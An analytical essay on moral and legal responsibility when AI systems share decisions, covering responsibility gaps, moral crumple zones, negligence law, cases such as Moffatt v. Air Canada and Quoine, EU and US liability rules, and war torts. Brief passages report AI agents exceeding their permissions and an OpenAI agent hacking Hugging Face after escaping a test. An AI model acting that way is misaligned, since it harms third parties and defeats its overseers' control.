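The first two premises are weaker because they don't specify what a person has to foresee. A drunk driver can't know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but we still blame him because he knew that drunk driving kills people. Seumas Miller argues similarly in a paper for HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank. He holds politicians and commanders morally responsible for the unjust harm done by a weapon they deploy if they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) argues that commanders have some control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, since they can at least decide not to use them.

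Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning could cover a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But Sparrow thinks the reasoning fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then take the blame for a choice the officer did not make. This distinction is hard to maintain, because in both cases the officer decides whether to use the weapon and mainly needs to know how often it goes wrong and how badly.

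Experience also makes more harms foreseeable. Learning machines were new to most workplaces when Matthias wrote, but AI agents have since exceeded their permissions often enough that every bank should expect it. A bank whose agent does so can't claim it was unforeseeable just because nobody predicted the exact steps.

The reply does not settle how luck should affect blame. Suppose two commanders carelessly deploy the same untested weapon, but only one commander's weapon kills civilians. Both took the same risk, yet most people would blame that commander far more. Miller's principle explains why both were reckless, but not why one should be held responsible for deaths that the other avoided causing only by chance.

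A shared decision can leave a real but narrow responsibility gap when taking the risk was right. Suppose a commander installs a thoroughly tested system that is expected to save a hundred people from rocket attacks but has a 1% chance of shooting down a civilian aircraft. There is no safer alternative, and the system shoots down an aircraft. The commander owes the families an explanation and help, but it's hard to say what she should have done differently. The Citigroup and Knight Capital failures don't fall into this gap, because each followed warnings that somebody could have acted on. Based on reports so far, the same is true of the strike on the school in Minab.

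### Blaming an organisation

An organisation can deserve blame even when none of its members did anything seriously wrong. Suppose one team at a bank buys a model that detects fraud, another sets the threshold for freezing accounts and a third handles complaints. Each team does its job reasonably well, but nobody is assigned to check whether the model freezes the accounts of recent immigrants too often. The bank is at fault for leaving that job undone, and it can apologise, compensate people and reorganise.

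In a related answer to Sparrow, Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks, so it can do the same for what autonomous weapons do. This is persuasive for decisions made inside an army. It helps less with a software company's engineers, who are outside the chain of command but may have influenced which targets the officers saw.

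Blaming an organisation also doesn't settle what its members deserve. A fine falls on shareholders, customers or taxpayers, most of whom had no part in the decision, while the executives who did can say that the organisation has already paid. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Victims would then have someone to address, and that person would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before deployment. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it, just as guaranteeing a friend's loan makes someone liable for the debt but not at fault if the friend defaults.

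### Are gaps rare, or even welcome?

Other philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This fits most large AI projects, in which developers, buyers, managers and users all make choices that affect the outcome. But if twelve people each deserve some blame, each can blame the other eleven, and the victim may be no better off than if nobody were responsible.

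Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility means. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility gaps and technology* connects this question to much older debates, especially over the importance of attitudes such as resentment. The commander whose well-tested system shot down an airliner doesn't deserve resentment but does owe the families an honest answer, so whether she is responsible depends on which of these the word means. In many cases where nobody seems to deserve blame, someone may therefore still have a duty to explain what happened.

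Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses may suffer for years. For example, a rescue helicopter may be able to reach only one of two groups of wounded soldiers. Letting a machine choose could relieve people of that burden, but only if they accept that nobody is to blame for the choice. However, somebody still has to decide which choices to hand over and what the machine should aim for. An institution could also pass off ordinary negligence as tragedy, for instance if it had only one helicopter because it had ignored requests for a second.

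### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what it would take for people to remain in control of an autonomous system, and so responsible for it. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of everyday responsibility, which holds that we are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is our own. Someone acting under the influence of a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions for meaningful human control.

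The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Good results so far don't prove that it does, because the condition also covers how the system would behave if the facts or the reasons changed. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that had avoided every school so far could have a similar flaw.

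The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to know, or be in a position to know, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognise that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a responsibility gap, because nobody meets both requirements. The gap comes from poor communication and training, and it could arise even with a completely predictable machine.

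Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, and meeting both does not make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to attack a town may have meaningful control over the weapon, and is to blame for the attack because of that control.

### Applying the test to an analyst and a bank manager

Suppose an analyst approves targets that software proposes, and she would never knowingly approve a strike on a school. One test of tracking is whether the strike would still go ahead if the building had become a school last year. It would if she and the software both relied on the same outdated database, however much she cares about civilians. The commander's reasons matter too. If he decides tonight that targets near hospitals need stronger evidence, but the software's rankings take a month to reflect this, the system will follow his old priorities until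 then.

The analyst fails the tracing condition if she doesn't know how often the software is wrong or how old its data are, or if she thinks of her click as clerical work. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that institutions expect people to supervise systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities, and that researchers now agree that "mere" control of this kind is not enough. But someone else may still be in control. If the officer who chose the software and set the pace understands the software's limits well, responsibility traces back to that officer.

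A bank manager might be accountable for an AI agent that can hold suspicious payments. She wants to stop fraud, but she also doesn't want to leave honest customers without money for rent. The agent could track both reasons even if she never looked at a payment. To check whether it does, the bank could give it pairs of test cases that differ only in whether the customer is about to miss a rent payment. If the agent treats both cases the same way, it is responding only to her concern about fraud. How responsive the agent must be is a moral judgment, because the theory requires sufficient responsiveness and the threshold depends on the setting.

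Tracing requires the manager to know what kinds of payment the agent tends to misjudge, and to accept that customers may rightly hold her to account for its errors. Her job description can't guarantee either. Her understanding can also go out of date overnight if the supplier replaces the underlying model, even though the bank's paperwork stays the same.

The analyst and the manager both have a duty that starts before any particular decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with such systems should check in advance whether the system will let them do what they ought to, and that designers should make this check possible. A manager who accepts responsibility for an agent without asking whether she can stop it is partly to blame if she later finds she can't.

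Tracing responsibility for a decision takes more than keeping records. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log can show which analyst clicked "approve" and when, but not whether she understood what she was approving. An institution that relies on the log alone may blame the wrong person.

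### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can absorb blame in a similar way after an automated system fails, even if that person had little control. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

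Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water escape, and the control room had no direct display of how much water was left. The operators thought there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the blocked pipe that set off the accident, but they had chosen to keep the reactor running.

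In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

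Elish doesn't deny that the operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, but she argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. The same thing seemed to happen in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software drove. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors never charged the company.

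Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, software errors caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the operators escaped blame for two reasons. They had no way to see the problem, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose, and the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiries had identified the cause. This suggests that operators are at most risk of unfair blame just after a highly publicised accident. But Elish chose cases that illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

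A responsibility gap, in which too little blame falls on anyone, can lead to a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on the wrong person, because people who can't find anyone clearly at fault may blame whoever was closest. Sparrow foresaw that if an army avoided a gap by always holding the commanding officer responsible, it would sometimes punish officers for things they couldn't control. A bank would make the same mistake if it gave a reviewer 200 files a day and then dismissed that person for missing an error, because the managers who set the workload had far more control over the result.

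### How people share out blame in experiments

Experiments with members of the public partly support Elish's account. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about fatal accidents in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the person more. An institution with a faulty system could therefore escape much of the blame if its human operator also made a mistake.

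People do blame software. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two experiments, each with 200 participants, for *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021). Participants read about bail decisions in which either a person or an AI system acted as judge or adviser. They blamed the AI about as much as they blamed a person who did the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they assigned human judges and advisers more responsibility than the AI for doing the job properly and for what should happen next.

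People can blame even a simple warning device if they think it is intelligent. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked people to judge drivers who had help from a warning system. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system when it was powered by AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, although they regarded both as tools. They also gave the AI more credit for accidents avoided than blame for accidents that happened.

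These results don't refute the premise that a machine can't deserve blame, since most people could be mistaken about that. But they do reveal a practical risk that anger at "the algorithm", which doesn't harm it, will distract people from the company that sold it or the manager who chose it.

Expectations of blame can also change how professionals use advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more leniently for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, participants were not similarly lenient towards a physician who rejected the advice. A physician who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to follow the software when it recommends standard care, even if the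 patient needs something else.

All four studies used short written scenarios in which participants knew exactly who had made which error. After a real accident, people often form an opinion about blame long before they have that information. None tested how people divide blame for a long series of actions by a present-day AI agent, where it may be much harder to identify which step was the mistake.

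### Is "responsible AI" enough?

Recent papers on military AI disagree about whether better procedures can solve the problem. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) argues that responsibility spreads across designers, operators and policymakers until nobody clearly holds it. It proposes that armed forces name the people accountable for each role, have auditors try to make systems fail using tests the developers haven't seen, and set stricter conditions for riskier uses. It also considers how these safeguards might have changed eight military cases from 1988 to 2025, and concludes that each would have addressed some failures but none would be enough alone. This is modest evidence, because it's easy to think of a safeguard once you know what went wrong. Naming people in advance would still help trace responsibility, provided they have the knowledge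 and power their role requires.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that this kind of work addresses the main moral question. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) writes that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" as AI becomes part of the foundations of military power. She develops the criticism in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026. She argues that years of research have not closed the responsibility gap in a way that takes ethics seriously, because so much of it concerns how to make systems comply with the law. An attack can be lawful and still wrong. Schwarz points out that the word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, so it implies a relationship with the people an action affects. She fears that responsibility could lose that meaning because the phrase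 "responsible AI" is so elastic.

Schwarz wants us to ask whether what we are doing now will lead to a more violent future. Chateigner's procedures are still useful, since a badly tested weapon is worse than a well-tested one. But they mostly concern how an armed force uses a weapon, while Schwarz is also concerned with the decision to build and rely on such weapons at all. An officer named as accountable for a targeting system can answer for how well people tested and supervised it, but the ministers and generals who decided that the country needed faster targeting should have to answer for that choice themselves.

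## Who is legally liable when a shared decision causes harm?

Liability depends on what the injured person can prove against each possible defendant. A court can order someone to pay compensation without deciding that they deserve moral blame, and people who deserve blame may never have to pay.

Suppose a retired teacher in Dublin asks a financial adviser where to invest €150,000. The adviser works for a small advice firm, which gets recommendations from an investment platform's AI service. The platform built that service on a model from an AI company. The service recommends a fund as low-risk because it has mistakenly used the rating of a different fund with a similar name. The adviser passes on the recommendation, the fund collapses and the teacher loses €60,000. She could try to recover the money from the adviser, the firm, the platform, the AI company or the state.

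### The adviser and the Hand formula

The teacher's claim against the adviser would be for negligence. She has to prove that the adviser owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent adviser and thereby caused her loss. The duty is easy to prove because she was a client. The adviser can't avoid this duty by blaming the software, just as a lawyer can't avoid court sanctions by blaming ChatGPT. Her claim is most likely to fail on the standard of care, if most competent advisers would also have trusted the rating.

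American judges often explain this standard with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A person should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the harm. English and Irish courts weigh much the same things without writing an equation.

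Suppose the AI service gives the wrong rating in 1% of its recommendations, and each mistake costs a client €60,000. The expected harm is €600 per recommendation. Having a second adviser read each one costs €50, but that adviser would see the same wrong rating on the same screen and approve it too. The review would prevent none of the harm, even though the formula seems to require it because €50 is less than €600.

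The formula gives the wrong answer here because it credits the review with preventing every mistake. As in the earlier test of whether a review is worth its cost, only the reduction in the probability of harm, from *P*₀ to *P*₁, should count:

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*.

The second reading leaves the probability at 1%, so its benefit is zero. If the adviser spends €20 worth of time comparing the rating with the fund's own published documents, and this catches four mistakes in five, the probability falls from 1% to 0.2%, which saves €480 on average. By this reasoning, skipping the comparison is negligent, but skipping the second reading is not.

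In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin discusses a harder example, a hospital tool that finds tumours from patterns no clinician can see. Htin argues that the burden of verifying its output is effectively infinite, which might lead a court to excuse everyone. It would be more accurate to say that looking at the scan takes little effort but does little to verify the output. The difference matters because a hospital or bank could otherwise present thousands of quick, useless reviews as proof that it took care.

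### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A professional can be negligent for ignoring a machine as well as for following one. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A lawyer or adviser who refuses to use a reliable AI tool could eventually face the same argument.

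Ignoring a warning can be negligent even if the warning is usually wrong. Suppose a bank's software flags a €20,000 transfer as possible fraud, and only one flag in ten is right. Phoning the customer costs €5 and would stop nearly all the frauds, so a call saves almost €2,000 on average. A clerk who lets the payment through without calling has probably been careless.

These claims are hard to prove, because the customer may never learn that the software gave a warning. The customer also has to show that a competent professional would have acted on it and that doing so would have prevented the loss. A good average record for the software doesn't settle this, since the professional may have had information that the software lacked. A note written at the time, giving the professional's reason for overriding the warning, is therefore useful evidence for either side. Without one, a professional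 may feel safer following the software, especially since experiments have found that people judge a physician more leniently for following an AI's advice to give standard care.

### The employer

The teacher can probably recover money most easily from the advice firm. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, and it usually has more money or better insurance than the employee. But this kind of claim fails if the adviser acted as a competent adviser would, because the adviser was then not negligent.

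The software can't fill that gap. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, quotes the law professor Deborah DeMott as saying that an AI agent "lacks capacity to be an 'agent'" in the legal sense. The teacher would have to show that the firm itself was careless, for example by giving its advisers three minutes per client or never telling them the ratings could be wrong.

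Htin wants courts to go further and treat it as negligent to give someone a reviewing role that isn't designed so that a person can perform it. In high-stakes work, this might mean training staff on how the system fails, or making a judge give reasons before seeing a risk score. Htin's approach would direct claims at the people who set the working conditions. Courts should still ask for evidence that a particular design works, because making people commit to a view before they see the system's output has failed in some experiments.

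Criminal and civil liability can also fall on different parties. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver, but Htin notes that Uber settled with the victim's family.

### The firm that deployed the system

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares, and it wrongly suggested that customers could claim a bereavement discount after booking. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

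In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Moffatt had to prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss (Sookman, 2024). The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one page against another.

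*Moffatt* settles less than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman points out that the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and might have won by showing that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully. The chatbot reportedly didn't use AI. Better Markets expects courts to hold companies to something close to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for what their AI agents do. That may happen, but *Moffatt* was decided on negligence, so it doesn't establish that standard.

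If a company promises that people will make a decision, a claimant can have a stronger case when an AI makes it instead. Families have sued the American insurer UnitedHealth for using an AI model to end payments for elderly patients' care. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let them sue for breach of contract, because the insurer had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The families don't need to prove that the model was badly made if they can show that it made those decisions. Better Markets reports that the court also ordered the company to give the families' lawyers access to the algorithm. The 90% error rate claimed in the complaint should be treated with caution, because it is based on denials overturned on appeal and very few patients appeal.

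The teacher in Dublin has a weaker position against the platform than Moffatt had against the airline, because she dealt only with her adviser. Courts are reluctant to make a company liable for purely financial losses to people it never dealt with. If she can show that the platform owed her a duty, though, its carelessness may be easy to prove. Suppose it makes 10,000 recommendations a year and could check all its ratings for €5,000. Checking would then cost 50 cents per recommendation, compared with €20 if each adviser did it separately. Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which here is the platform.

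### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Some legal claims depend on what a party knew when it made a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as a party's knowledge when two programs trade with each other without human supervision.

In April 2017, a software fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its market with hardly any orders. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold the currency ether at about 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had set this price as a fallback for when market data ran out. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically to cover their debts. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

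Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of a mistake, but this defence requires the other side to have known about the mistake. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer and had acted to take advantage of that. The programmer had not, so a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw such a price would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

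The majority's approach suits deterministic programs, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* notes that the programmer's knowledge was relevant because such a program generally does only what its programmer told it to. An AI agent told to get the best price might recognise and exploit another trader's typing error, although no programmer had thought of that. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should then count.

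The trial court considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software, but the Court of Appeal also considered what the programmer knew up to the time of the contract. A firm that sees its agent profiting from other people's errors and leaves it running may therefore have trouble claiming ignorance of the next error. A firm that doesn't monitor its agent has a better defence, which unfortunately gives firms a reason not to monitor.

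### The developer

The teacher would probably find the AI company the hardest to win against. To prove negligence, she would need to find a specific failure in how the company built or tested the model, and show that this failure, rather than the platform's data or the adviser's carelessness, caused her loss. The companies she is suing hold most of the evidence.

Under product liability law, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, after a court that used it released the man later accused of killing her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida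 let a mother bring product claims against Character.AI over the design of its chatbot app after her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

Developers have also won. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the host's defamation claim, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the story, and partly because the host failed to show that OpenAI had been careless. Sookman notes that Air Canada, by contrast, did not appear to rely on any warning or disclaimer.

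A supplier is more exposed to liability when its software makes the decision for its clients. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could count as the employers' agent under discrimination law if they had given it the task of rejecting applicants. In 2025 the judge let age discrimination claims proceed as a collective action. The judge treated the company, not the program, as the agent, which is consistent with DeMott's point. Lending has its own discrimination laws, but a lender's software supplier could face a similar argument.

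AI agents raise a further problem because they act on others who never agreed to deal with them. In March 2026, another federal judge in California barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from password-protected Amazon accounts that customers, but not Amazon, had given it permission to use. An appeals court then paused the order. Until the dispute is resolved, a developer can't assume that a user's consent protects it from claims by the business its agent deals with.

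### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU directive will treat software, including AI, as a product, an issue that has divided American courts. It will apply to products newly sold from 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and the maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Htin highlights a presumption of a defect or causal link that can apply when an AI system is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty explaining how it caused the harm. The victim must still show that the defect or causal link is likely, and the company can then try to disprove it.

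These rules will do little to help the teacher, because they cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. They do not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, such as those from a bad investment or a refused loan. The directive will therefore matter much more for medical devices and self-driving cars than for most decisions by courts and banks.

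The AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 might have helped the teacher more. It dealt with claims based on fault, which could have included financial loss and discrimination where national law already allowed such claims. She would still have had to prove the fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Once she had shown a relevant fault, a court could also have presumed that it led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

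### American proposals on developers' liability

Members of the US Congress have proposed several changes, but none is law. In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would set safety requirements for frontier models (the most advanced ones), impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they don't compensate victims.

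The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The clearest example of such a third party is a company like Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent hacked after escaping from a test. The draft might also cover an agent that sends a stranger's money to a fraudster. It is less clear that a bad recommendation would count as the model's action if a human adviser passed it on.

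Other bills address what a claimant has to prove. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let a court infer that a product was defective without proof of a specific defect. The harm would have to be of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, according to the text on congress.wiki. This would help claimants who can't examine how a model works, but proving what defects "ordinarily" cause will be difficult while the systems are new.

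Some proposals would instead shield developers from liability in return for disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls liability a stick and immunity a carrot. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give developers a safe harbour from lawsuits if they disclose details such as their training data and evaluation methods, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain liable for malpractice, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. This division of liability makes sense if professionals can use the disclosures to catch errors. In the teacher's case, a long technical document about the model would not have shown the adviser that one fund had the wrong rating.

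### Contracts and insurance

Even when a court holds somebody liable, a contract may determine who finally pays. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability to business customers, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the platform pays the AI company €300,000 a year, and a faulty update to its model causes 100 investors to lose €60,000 each. If the platform has to compensate them, it pays €6 million and, with a cap of one year's fees, can recover at most €300,000 from the AI company.

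A cap of this kind binds only the businesses that signed the contract. It doesn't stop the teacher from suing the AI company, though she has the weakest claim against the company. The platform could more easily prove what went wrong, but it has agreed not to recover most of its loss.

Some reformers want to restrict these terms. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would void business-to-business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* describes a draft that would make terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. Developers would probably respond by raising prices or declining to supply risky uses. Small firms such as the teacher's adviser would benefit most, because a large bank can already negotiate its own terms.

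Whether a small firm can pay damages often depends on its insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI failures. An advice firm that doesn't read its renewal documents could unknowingly lose cover for a tool its staff use every day, and a client who wins in court may then collect very little.

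Htin sees insurers as a kind of regulator, because a firm will adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves in premiums. This works only if insurers offer cover and can estimate the risk. A policy that excludes harm caused by AI gives a firm a reason to avoid AI, but no guidance on how to use it more safely.

### Suing the state at home

The teacher would almost certainly lose if she sued the regulator for letting the platform operate. Ireland's central bank, like many financial regulators, is not liable for damages unless it acted in bad faith. The usual justification is that a regulator afraid of lawsuits would supervise too cautiously, and that taxpayers should not have to cover every investment loss.

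American judges have even stronger protection, because they are immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions, including those based on a misleading risk score. A defendant jailed because of such a score can appeal, which may end the detention but doesn't compensate for the weeks in jail. A client whose lawyer lost a case by citing invented court decisions can at least sue the lawyer. But the client usually has to prove that competent work would have won the case, so a client with a weak case may recover nothing.

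### Criminal intent and command responsibility in war

Suppose an officer approves a target that software has wrongly labelled as a barracks, and the strike destroys a school. The most relevant war crime is intentionally attacking civilians. An officer who honestly believed the building was a barracks did not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief was careless. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for some war crimes, but ordinary negligence generally isn't.

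Weapons that choose their own targets make intent even harder to find. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe two gaps in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. The first is that the system carries out the attack but can't form criminal intent. The second is the delay between the decision to deploy the system and the attack, which lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do.

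Prosecutors can sometimes hold military commanders responsible for crimes they did not order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes, knew about the crimes or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime, and an officer who approved a strike by honest mistake may not have committed one either, so there may be no crime for which to hold the commander responsible.

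The knowledge requirement is a further obstacle. In the *Blaškić* case, which Malik and colleagues discuss, the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard and held that a commander must have had information that gave notice of offences. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but a system that acts in milliseconds may produce no warning before the harm. Officers reportedly received warnings about old target data before the strike on the Minab school, but even those gave notice of possible mistakes, not of crimes. The International Criminal Court would also have trouble hearing a case about the strike, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

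### State responsibility

A strike is easier to attribute to a state than to a guilty individual. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's own organs counts as the state's conduct. Malik and colleagues argue that an attack by the armed forces is therefore attributable to the state whether a soldier or a machine carried it out. Some writers rely instead on Article 8, which covers private groups and requires proof that the state effectively controlled the operation. Applying that test to a state's own military would make the case needlessly harder to prove.

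A claimant still has to show that the attack broke international law. If the attackers took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, the state may owe nothing. When a state is responsible, it must make reparation, usually to the victims' state rather than to their families. Families generally can't bring the claim themselves, and an international court can hear it only if the attacking state has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

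Victims who sue in the attacker's own courts face legal immunity. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because the deaths arose from combat. Four years later, the United States agreed to a payment in a settlement with Iran's government. By the court's reasoning, a company that supplies targeting software would have a strong defence in American courts.

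### Rebecca Crootof's "war torts"

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should be responsible for "war torts", which she defined as serious violations of the law of war, including those an autonomous weapon commits without anyone intending them. The idea comes from civil law, in which a company can owe compensation for an accident without anyone committing a crime. In a 2022 article, she argued that states should pay for civilian harm in war even when the attack was lawful.

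Compensation would give victims money, which neither a criminal trial nor a regulator's report provides, and it could also lead armed forces to prepare more carefully. Suppose 2,000 hours of extra checks on a target list cost $200,000, and a mistaken strike on a school would cost the state $80 million in compensation. The checks would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of such a strike by more than 0.25 percentage points. At present, the families bear most of that loss, so it doesn't appear in the attacker's budget.

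A rich state might treat compensation as the price of killing civilians and carry on. But criminal law would still apply to intentional attacks, and requiring no compensation would not deter states more. A more serious problem is that states would have to agree to the scheme and admit to strikes they now often deny. States that can't agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept open-ended liability for using them.

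### Who bears the loss?

| Decision | Who is most likely to pay | Where claims tend to fail | Who otherwise bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's work | The law firm or its insurer | The client can't prove that careful work would have won | The client |
| An American judge's ruling | Usually nobody | Judges are immune from damages | The defendant, or the victim of a released offender |
| Financial advice or a payment | The firm that dealt with the customer | The customer can't prove carelessness, or that more care would have prevented the loss | The customer |
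| A military strike | The attacking state, if it chooses to | There is no intent to prove, or no court that can hear the claim | Civilians and their families |

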